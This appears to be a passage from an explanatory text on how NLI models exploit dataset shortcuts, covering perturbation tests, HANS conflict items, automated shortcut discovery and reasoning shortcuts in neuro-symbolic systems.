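| Nouns and verbs only | 52.9 |

Removing nouns lowered accuracy much more on ANLI, whose writers had to fool a trained model. RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI's first round fell from 73.8% to 43.7%. Talman and colleagues concluded that ANLI contains fewer cues.

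But some damaged items can still be solved legitimately. One noun-less pair that BERT labelled correctly has the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". "Not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the missing nouns were, so a person could guess "contradiction" too. In a follow-up, *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022), the effect of removing words varied widely between tasks. Without nouns, RoBERTa's accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive fell only from 94.6% to 87.3%, since words like "awful" remain. Its score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 64 to 18, on a scale where 0 is chance. RoBERTa could also guess some missing nouns. It guessed a hidden noun correctly 34% of the time in otherwise intact sentences, and 15% of the time when all the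 other nouns were missing too.

Results from shuffling need similar care. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) tested RoBERTa on 100 shuffled versions of each MultiNLI item. For items RoBERTa had originally got right, it labelled 71% of the shuffled versions correctly on average. The paper also reports that RoBERTa labelled at least one version correctly for 98.7% of all items, which is less informative because a model guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. Two NLI experts who labelled 200 shuffled pairs scored 58% and 38%. These scores show that the pairs are hard for people, but they can't be compared fairly with RoBERTa's because the study used only pairs that RoBERTa got right.

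Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, argue that scrambled text has no correct label, so a reliable model should be unsure about it. When they sorted the words of each MultiNLI hypothesis alphabetically, RoBERTa kept 79% of its original answers, with an average confidence of about 95%. Such high confidence is hard to defend, but the sorted text may still have had some meaning, because a patient reader can often work out the original sentence.

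### Measuring how much performance survives

Scores before and after damage are hard to compare across datasets, because a model that starts close to chance has little to lose. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore report the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on intact text, s_pert is the score on damaged ("perturbed") text, and c is the score expected from guessing. An R of 100 means the score did not drop, and an R of 0 means it fell to chance.

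Their RoBERTa model scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI items and 72.8% without nouns. With three labels, c is 33.3%, so R = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72. On the third round of ANLI, a larger RoBERTa fell from 45.5% to 33.8%. This drop of 11.7 points is smaller than the 15-point drop on MultiNLI, but R is only about 4 because the model lost nearly all of its accuracy above chance. But when the intact score is this low, a small error in either score changes R a lot.

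Damage can also push a model towards one answer. With nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI items, compared with 52% on intact text. Some of its lost accuracy therefore comes from a preference for one answer, even where its scores still distinguish between items. Centred accuracy corrects for this preference. For each kind of damage, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis average the model's score for each answer across all items, then subtract that average from the answer's score on each item before picking the highest-scoring answer.

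Suppose a model's scores for noun-less items average 5 for neutral, 2 for contradiction and 1 for entailment. On one item the scores are 4, 3 and 1, so the model's raw choice is neutral. Subtracting the averages gives −1, +1 and 0, which changes the choice to contradiction. This subtraction doesn't use the correct labels. An earlier method, *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), estimates the same kind of preference by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A".

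For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on MultiNLI without nouns, the correction raises the retained share of above-chance performance from 22% (raw accuracy) to 49% (centred accuracy).

### Memorisation or shortcuts?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models from several developers and compared them with fine-tuned BERT-type and RoBERTa-type models. The table shows scores on intact text and R after all nouns were removed. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

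| System | MultiNLI, intact (%) | ANLI, intact (%) | MultiNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 | 72 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 49 | 25 |
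| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly retained a larger share on MultiNLI (36–72%) than on ANLI (14–29%). Mistral's 36% may be too low, because its provider doesn't return the answer scores needed for centring, and the next lowest figure is 47%. Size made little difference on MultiNLI, where the two OLMo models retained almost the same share. Low scores on intact ANLI items can't explain the gap between the datasets, since Qwen scored 75.2% on those items and still retained only 29%.

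One possible explanation is memorisation. MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so a language model's training data may include its items, and the model may recognise them even without nouns. The other possible explanation is that the damage leaves shortcuts intact. If models rely on memory, damage should reduce their accuracy less on items they have seen than on new ones. If they rely on shortcuts, damage should reduce their accuracy less on items with strong cues, whether or not they have seen those items, until it removes the cues too.

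To look for signs of memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid a word in each item and asked Qwen to restore it. Qwen succeeded on 43–70% of items in most tasks, but often by copying the word from the other sentence. When they excluded words that appeared in both sentences, it restored 29% on MultiNLI and 27–34% on the ANLI rounds, so MultiNLI did not stand out. Nor did it stand out in another check, which used the probability a model assigns to the rarest words in an item.

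The developers of OLMo publish their training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could check more directly by searching it for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises but over 70% of those in the first two ANLI rounds, many of which come from Wikipedia. The models had probably seen more of ANLI's text, yet they retained less on ANLI. Across the four open models, the researchers made 80 comparisons between items whose premises appeared in the data and items whose premises did not. Seven showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

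These checks make memorisation an unlikely main explanation, but they have gaps. The search used training data for OLMo 2, the previous version, and could find only exact copies. Finding a premise also doesn't mean the model saw it with its hypothesis and label. Long hypotheses turned up so rarely that the same comparison wasn't possible for them.

To look for shortcuts, the researchers divided MultiNLI into easy and hard items using a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis. When nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones. The difference grew to 10.2 points with shuffled words and 18.1 points with no premise. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen showed the same pattern. When only nouns and verbs remained, the pattern reversed, and the three models lost 2.3–4.4 points more on easy items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute this to the loss of function words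 (grammatical words, as opposed to nouns or verbs), especially negations such as "not" and "never".

However, this test removes adjectives and adverbs as well as function words, and the tagging scheme counts "not" and "never" as adverbs. Qwen's R on MultiNLI is 34 when only nouns and verbs are kept, but 76 when adjectives and adverbs are kept too. When only adverbs are removed, all four open models have a lower R on MultiNLI (73–77) than on ANLI (82–84), which fits the idea that negation matters more on MultiNLI.

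Ordinary reading could also explain the reversal. Deleting "not" from "He was not there" changes the sentence's meaning, so a careful reader would make mistakes too. The result without premises is better evidence of shortcuts, because the model was given only the hypothesis and still did relatively well on the items that a simple word-based classifier could solve.

### Newly written items

The strongest evidence comes from 368 items that none of the models could have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and discarded any that shared a 13-word sequence with OLMo's data. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the models tested, generated the hypotheses, either in MultiNLI's style or without its best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only items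 where the labels agreed and no one reported a problem. This left 168 MultiNLI-style and 148 cue-free items. The other 52 pair old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences. A negation word appears in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones.

The next table gives the MultiNLI-style result first in each cell and the cue-free result second.

| Model | Intact text, accuracy (%) | No nouns, R | Nouns and verbs only, R |
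|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 / 97.3 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 / 98.0 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 / 94.6 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 / 98.0 | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 / 94.6 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 / 96.6 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 / 93.2 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 / 93.9 | 50 / 42 | not tested |

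When nouns were removed, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free items. Memory of the items can't explain either result. The models also retained about as much on the new MultiNLI-style items as on MultiNLI itself, so memorisation isn't needed to explain their performance on MultiNLI.

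This comparison is also better controlled than one between MultiNLI and ANLI, which differ in premise length, sources and difficulty. But it is small, most items had only one annotator, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer. Some differences are only a few points, and the models' agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because they all answered the same items.

On the old benchmarks, Grok 4.7, whose reasoning can't be turned off, retained 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. This gap is much smaller than for most other models, mainly because Grok did unusually well on ANLI. It may have done so by working out the missing words. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) similarly found that reasoning models given a test's answer choices without the question often tried to guess the question. On science-test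 items they answered correctly this way, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% on items they got wrong.

Nobody has checked whether Grok does this with missing nouns, and its earlier results are raw accuracy on only 400 items per benchmark. On the new items it behaves like the other models, retaining 50% in MultiNLI's style and 42% without cues. This doesn't contradict its earlier results, because the new items, unlike ANLI's, aren't written to fool a model. If Grok can reconstruct difficult passages, that could narrow the gap between its MultiNLI and ANLI results, and it could still do better when a hypothesis contains a cue.

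Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could reach GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok only through a provider, and these hosted models gave conflicting results. When nouns were removed from the new MultiNLI-style items, all four lost 17–28 points less on easy items than on hard ones, so they can benefit from the cues. But on MultiNLI itself, removing nouns gave none of them this advantage, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items. DeepSeek showed a reliable advantage on MultiNLI only when the premise was missing.

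The hosted models were tested on a smaller sample of MultiNLI, which makes modest effects harder to detect but doesn't explain GPT-4o's result in the opposite direction. Their training data are secret, so they may have memorised parts of MultiNLI, although the new items show that the pattern can occur without memorisation. They may also use cues that the classifier can't detect, such as word overlap or the combinations of premise and hypothesis words that Feng and colleagues found in SNLI.

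Knowledge of the subject can also make up for damaged text. On BioASQ's biomedical questions, five models retained 83–96% of their original performance when only the nouns and verbs of the evidence passages remained. They retained 38–47% on MultiNLI, but there both sentences were damaged, whereas BioASQ's questions stayed intact. A model that answers from memory when evidence is missing may still use evidence when it is present. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of language models that label text for researchers, warns that models may follow a text that conflicts with what they know and still fill in unsupported information where the text leaves something out.

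The same distinction applies to NLI. On intact cue-free items, the eight models scored 93–98%, only 1–5 points below their scores on the MultiNLI-style items. They can evidently use the familiar cues when nouns are missing and do without them when the text is complete. The cue-free items are easy and exclude only the best-known hypothesis cues, so the models may still have used word overlap or some other shortcut. But these scores show that the models' success on NLI does not depend entirely on MultiNLI's typical phrasing. A correct answer on an intact MultiNLI item could come from the cue, the inference or both.

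## Building test pairs on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer

Results from damaged text are hard to interpret, because a model that still answers correctly may have worked out the missing words. A tester can avoid this by leaving the sentences intact and choosing conflict items, pairs for which the shortcut and the correct reasoning give different labels.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the best-known set of conflict items for NLI. They start from the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", which are labelled entailment. A model could get this pair right by understanding the passive or by relying on word overlap. Swapping the judge and the actor in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge". The overlap is still complete, but the label is now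 non-entailment, so a model that relies on overlap will get it wrong.

The tester has to describe the shortcut precisely enough to predict its answers, and has to check that using it improves accuracy on the training data. The test needs both conflict items, on which the shortcut gives the wrong label, and matched items, on which it gives the right one. The two groups should use the same vocabulary and be equally plausible, so that they differ mainly in whether the shortcut works.

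### Three heuristics and the data that reward them

HANS targets three shortcuts, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics.

| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Correct here | Wrong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
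| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, because a clause is an unbroken run of words, and any run of words from the premise is made up of the premise's words. The reverse doesn't hold, since "the lawyer danced" is an unbroken run of words in the sentence about the senator but isn't a clause there, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near".

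All three heuristics usually give the right label on the MNLI (MultiNLI) training pairs they cover. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the pairs it covers. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic, so each is right for about 95%.

Even the 261 contradicting pairs do little to train a model out of the heuristic. In 133 of them, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" when only the premise is negated, and still use the first for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs to counter the heuristic, about one in 3,000 of the training set.

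However, the overlap heuristic in this strict form covers only about 0.6% of the training pairs, so it can't explain much of a model's score on MNLI. A model could more plausibly learn a looser version, in which more shared words make "entailment" more likely. Such a model would still make errors on HANS, because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

### Writing the items

McCoy and colleagues generated the items from templates. One subsequence template has the premise "The N1 P the N2 V" and the hypothesis "The N2 V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. Filling it in gives "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each of the three heuristics has five templates for matched items and five for conflict items, and each of the 30 templates produces 1,000 items. In overlap items, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of words from the premise, and in subsequence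 items it is never a complete grammatical unit of the premise, so each item tests only the heuristic it was written for.

Two controls rule out easier explanations for a model's answers. A model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read, so McCoy and colleagues used nouns such as "doctor", "lawyer" and "actor", which can all plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the items require. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can be expected to know this only if it has seen "believed" followed by a clause.

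HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the premise says that the judge helped the actor, the actor may have helped the judge too, so the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" is strictly neutral. But the premise suggests that he didn't, and crowd workers might have called the pair a contradiction. The models still chose among three labels, and McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Merging the labels before training gave similar results.

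Because HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", a model that picked one of the three original labels at random would answer "non-entailment" two thirds of the time, scoring 33% on matched items and 67% on conflict items. The merging also means that HANS can't show whether a model distinguishes "tries to" from "fails to", since both lead to "non-entailment" when the hypothesis repeats the embedded sentence.

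*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) matches the two kinds of item more closely by giving both the same premise. From "The girl who greets the dog laughs", a tester can write a true hypothesis, "The girl laughs", and a false one, "The dog laughs". Both share three words with the premise, but only the false one appears in it as an unbroken run of words.

### Scoring the two halves separately

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) does not use word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN receives a parse of each sentence. BERT was then among the best models for the task. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the figures for matched items are averages over the three heuristics.

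| Model | MNLI | Matched items | Conflict, overlap | Conflict, subsequence | Conflict, constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

The last column is misleading on its own. A model that guesses at random scores 50% on HANS, and so does one that always answers "entailment", which scores 100% on the matched half and 0% on the other. DA, ESIM and SPINN were close to always answering "entailment".

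When a paper reports only the overall score, a reader can recover the two halves from one more number, the share of items that the model labelled "entailment". Let *a* be the overall accuracy, *p* that share, *m* the accuracy on matched items and *c* the accuracy on conflict items. The halves are equally large, so

a = (m + c) / 2 and p = (m + 1 − c) / 2,

which gives

m = a + p − 0.5 and c = a − p + 0.5.

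Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* that BERT scored 52% on HANS, averaged over ten training runs, and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the items. This implies that it got 97% of the matched items and 7% of the conflict items right. They also trained BERT with an extra input, a text version of a graph showing who did what to whom (an Abstract Meaning Representation, or AMR). These models scored 47% and answered "non-entailment" on 86.6% of the items, so by the same formula they got 10% of the matched items and 84% of the conflict items right. The two sets of models behaved in nearly opposite ways, although their overall scores differ by only five points.

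Results for single templates in the 2019 test show that BERT did not apply the heuristics everywhere, though it came close on many templates. It got 39% right on one conjunction template, in which, for example, "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" doesn't entail "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". For "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly classified "The doctor resigned" as not entailed about half the time, but it never did so for "The lawyer danced".

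Another template tests the kind of verb inference used in composed problems. "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" leaves open whether the lawyer saw the banker, whereas "remembered that" implies that he did. BERT scored 99% on the "remembered" type and 22% on the "said" type, so it mostly treated both kinds of verb as implying that the embedded sentence is true. Ross and Pavlick found the same tendency in people, but it was much weaker.

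### Are the items fair?

Some HANS sentences are odd. Few people would write "The lawyer by the actor ran", and "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" misleads readers into thinking that the actors presented the doctors. McCoy and colleagues therefore also tested people. They recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers and excluded the 105 who got at least one of ten simple control questions wrong. The rest averaged 76%, compared with 92% for Mechanical Turk workers on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who didn't know the project averaged 97%.

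HANS is therefore harder than MNLI for ordinary readers, and a model shouldn't be expected to score 100%. But the workers scored 75% on matched items and 77% on conflict items, so their mistakes don't follow the heuristics. Odd wording can't explain BERT's failure on the swaps, because "The doctor visited the lawyer" is an ordinary sentence.

Merging neutral and contradiction also leaves less room for dispute about the labels, because the boundary between those two is unclear. The linguists' 97% indicates that the remaining boundary, between entailment and everything else, is clear for most items.

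A more serious objection is that MNLI contains too few counterexamples for any model to learn from. McCoy and colleagues largely accept this. BERT does well on other grammar tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed for the subject-object swaps, but training on MNLI didn't lead it to use that information to judge entailment. Architecture also has some influence, since SPINN did better than ESIM on two of the three kinds of conflict item with the same training data.

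This objection is important to anyone who wants to know what BERT could learn. But a model that answers "entailment" regardless of who paid whom has not shown that it understands the passive, whatever the reason for its answers.

### Training on conflict items

To test whether better training data would help, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-style items to MNLI, about 8% of its original size, and retrained the models. BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy stayed about the same (84.1% before, 84.4% after). DA reached only 26% on the overlap conflict items. DA doesn't use word order, so it can't distinguish most of these items from matched ones.

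A perfect score on familiar templates may only mean that BERT had memorised them. McCoy and colleagues checked this by leaving six of the 30 templates out of the added data, retraining BERT, and testing it on those six. They did this five times, so that each template was left out once. The table shows some of BERT's results alongside its scores after training on MNLI alone.

| Template left out of training | Correct label | MNLI alone (%) | With the other templates added (%) |
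|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| "said that..." | non-entailment | 22 | 98 |
| "remembered that..." | entailment | 99 | 43 |
| "Unless the senators ran, ..." → The senators ran | non-entailment | 50 | 100 |
| "Because the banker ran, ..." → The banker ran | entailment | 100 | 3 |
| Passive, roles reversed | non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Passive, roles correct | entailment | 100 | 0 |

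The swaps look like a real success, but the "unless" items don't. After training, BERT answered "non-entailment" both for these and for the "because" items, which were left out of the same training run. That answer is right for "unless" and wrong for "because", so BERT had replaced one crude rule with another. A tester who looked only at the conflict items would have missed this and reported perfect transfer.

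The passives failed for a different reason. The two passive templates were left out in different runs, so BERT always saw one of them. It apparently learned that passive premises always had that template's label, and applied the label to the other template too.

Averaged over all templates, each scored when it was held out, BERT's accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on conflict items, fell from 98% to 73% on matched items, and rose from 55% to 64% overall. Much of the apparent progress on conflict items therefore came from BERT predicting "non-entailment" more often.

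A test on sentences from another research group gave better evidence of learning. The sentences were comparisons in which two animals trade places, with a vocabulary and a construction that HANS doesn't use. After the extra training, BERT's accuracy on the conflict items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on the matched items stayed at 100%, so a general bias towards "non-entailment" can't explain the gain. BERT may have done poorly on the long sentences because those in HANS are mostly short.

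### When the same training gives different models

All the BERT results in the 2019 tables come from single training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

The 100 models performed almost identically on MNLI. They scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1% of the items. Of the 9,815 items, 6,526 were answered correctly by every model and 526 by none. Some of the items that every model got wrong have high word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. In one, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names.

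On the conflict items in HANS, the same models differed widely.

| Conflict items | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overlap items | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – subject-object swap | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All subsequence items | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
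| All constituent items | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

MNLI scores could not have distinguished the best of these models from the worst. The earlier 0% on swaps came from one trained model. In the table, models trained the same way averaged 19% on swaps, and at least one reached 66%, but every run failed on passives.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small accidents decide which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this. The training runs ended in different basins, which are separate regions of weight space with low training error. Grouping the 100 models by basin gives nearly the same two groups as grouping them by their scores on the overlap conflict items. One group used grammatical structure with some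 success, while the other treated sentences much like unordered bags of words.

A score from one run is therefore evidence only about the model trained in that run. To say that a training method produces or prevents a shortcut, a researcher needs several runs and should report how much their scores vary.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

HANS can only detect heuristics that its designers thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search, using language models in place of people at most steps:

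1. GPT-4o reads unlabelled MNLI pairs and proposes surface patterns, each as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates.
2. The program removes duplicates and faulty code, then tests whether each pattern goes with a particular label. It repeats the test on separate data and keeps the ten best patterns.
3. It looks at training pairs that have the pattern but a different label. These are natural conflict items. A model that relies on the pattern should choose the wrong label more often here than on pairs without it.
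4. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the program measures whether the model's probability for the associated label falls.

The ten patterns included three versions of word overlap (for entailment), negation in the hypothesis (for contradiction) and a hypothesis much longer than its premise (for neutral). Overlap had the largest effects. Rewriting pairs to remove an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 points on average. The program classified BERT as relying on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six, with the same results in all three training runs.

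Ravuru and Srivastava argue that a strong cue in the data need not affect a model. Their example is the tenth pattern, in which the premise contains a word like "always" and the hypothesis a word like "never". It had the strongest link to its label, but the test did not show that either model relied on it. This result is weak evidence that the models ignored the pattern. Removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points, more than removing two of the patterns that the test showed BERT relied on. The test had only 27 rewritten pairs and would probably have missed an effect of this size.

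Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge other limits of the rewriting step. When a pair contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured effect of any one pattern may be too large. A human reviewer checked 50 rewritten NLI pairs and found that five no longer clearly had the original label. The program also can't find shortcuts that don't fit into a line of code, such as those based on topic or style.

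Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to train models that depend on them less. Their best method on HANS is a form of product of experts. A small model predicts the label from the patterns alone, and training combines its prediction with the main model's. The main model learns little from pairs whose label the small model already predicts correctly, so it learns more from the rest. Training also gives extra weight to pairs whose label is unusual for their pattern. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

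| Model and training | Conflict, overlap (%) | Conflict, subsequence (%) | Conflict, constituent (%) | All of HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 1.7 |
| BERT, debiased | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 19.3 ± 5.3 | 34.7 ± 0.9 | 65.0 ± 4.4 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |
| RoBERTa, debiased | 90.2 ± 3.4 | 39.8 ± 6.8 | 55.2 ± 3.8 | 78.6 ± 0.6 |

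The debiased BERT gained 12.6 points overall without training on any HANS items, and lost at most 1.2 on MNLI. That is a substantial improvement, but the model still got only 37% of the conflict items right. The spread on the overlap items is very wide, as it was in the 100 runs, and three runs are too few to estimate it well. The overall score doesn't show most of this variation. The overall score also implies that accuracy on matched items fell from about 99% to 93%, although Ravuru and Srivastava put it above 97%.

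RoBERTa's performance depended heavily on the heuristic being tested. Even with ordinary training, it rejected most hypotheses that merely rearranged the premise's words, but it accepted most that copied an unbroken run of those words. None of the ten patterns describes such a run, so the search would not have revealed this weakness.

### HANS scores for language models

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that GPT-3 was the only major large language model whose release paper included NLI results. They tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. On HANS, as on most of their NLI benchmarks, these models did poorly without examples in the prompt and much better with even one. Adding more examples helped, up to about ten.

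The examples may only have clarified the task. But since they came from the benchmarks' own data, they could also have shown the models that a premise can contain every word of the hypothesis without entailing it. In that case, they had a similar effect to McCoy and colleagues' extra training, on a smaller scale. It is less likely that the models had memorised test items. Madaan and colleagues searched the training data of two models of their own, built like Llama 3, and found almost no text from HANS.

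Min and colleagues report that GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 scored 75% on HANS. Even if GPT-4o got every matched item right, it must have got at least 64% of the conflict items right to reach 82%. It therefore can't have been answering "entailment" almost every time, as the models of 2019 did. Its remaining errors could still follow the heuristics, but the overall score doesn't show whether they do.

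A higher HANS score doesn't always mean better inference. Adding AMR graphs to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. Min and colleagues found that the graphs made small differences in wording more noticeable, which led GPT-4o to answer "non-entailment" more often. This helps on HANS, where such differences often change the label, but hurts on ordinary pairs that say the same thing in different words.

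Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o was released in 2024. Several of them did well on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's cue-free items, so they would probably do well on simple subject-object swaps. But the cue-free items don't test word overlap, so separate scores on the two halves of HANS would be better evidence.

Small models can still lean towards "entailment". Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested a new type of model that returns a probability for each possible answer without writing text. The smallest, Tev1-0.8B, got 66% of 300 HANS items right when choosing among the NLI labels and 65% when judging the hypothesis true or false. Half of the items were entailments, but its average probability for "true" was 77%. In addition, 15% of its true-or-false judgements changed when the same request also asked for the NLI label.

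The larger models of this type, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, gave more trustworthy probabilities. On HANS, the average gap between their stated probability and their actual accuracy was 3–9 points. For Gemma4-8B, a conventional language model, the gap was 14 points when Delaunay read the probabilities directly from its first output token and 38 points when Gemma wrote them out. A small gap means that users get some warning when the model is likely to be wrong. It doesn't mean that the model avoids the heuristics, because a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% has no gap.

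## Why correct combined answers may not show which parts were learned

A conflict item can show that a model doesn't depend on one particular shortcut, but a model can answer every composed problem correctly, conflict items included, without recognising the parts. Research on neuro-symbolic AI shows that this can happen even in systems designed to work from the parts to the whole. In these systems, a neural network turns an input, such as a photo, into named concepts, and a fixed rule computes the answer from them. Training usually supplies only the correct final answers, because labelling every concept is expensive. The network can then learn the wrong concepts and still get every answer right, which researchers in this field call a reasoning shortcut.

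### Stopping for the wrong reason

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. The car's network reports whether a dashcam image contains a red light and whether it contains a pedestrian. The rule is to stop if either is present. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops exactly when it should. More training images would not help, even if they covered every combination of lights and pedestrians.

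The confusion becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency as long as nobody is on the road. The network mistakes the pedestrian ahead for a red light, so the ambulance drives on. Even in the original car, the explanation for stopping would be false, since it would cite a red light that isn't there.

### When the answers determine the concepts

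Let g stand for the true concepts in an input, such as "no red light, pedestrian", and let β be the rule that turns concepts into a label. A mapping α describes what the network reports, so that it outputs α(g) when the true concepts are g. For a network that has learned the right concepts, α(g) = g. But the network's answers on the training data are all correct as long as

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

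Any other mapping that meets this condition is a reasoning shortcut. In the car example, α maps "no red light, pedestrian" to "red light, no pedestrian", and β gives "stop" for both.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, derived a formula for counting the mappings that survive. Subtracting the correct one gives

number of shortcuts = Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1,

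where the sum runs over all the mappings α that the network is able to learn, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The formula rests on three assumptions:

- The label depends on the input only through the concepts, and always obeys the rule.
- Each input has exactly one true set of concepts.
- The rule gives exactly one label for each set of concepts.

It also counts only deterministic mappings, in which the network always outputs the same concepts for the same true concepts. A network could instead split its probability between "red light" and "pedestrian". Under the same assumptions, systems that reason with probabilities can have such mixed shortcuts only if they also have deterministic ones, so a count of zero rules out both kinds.

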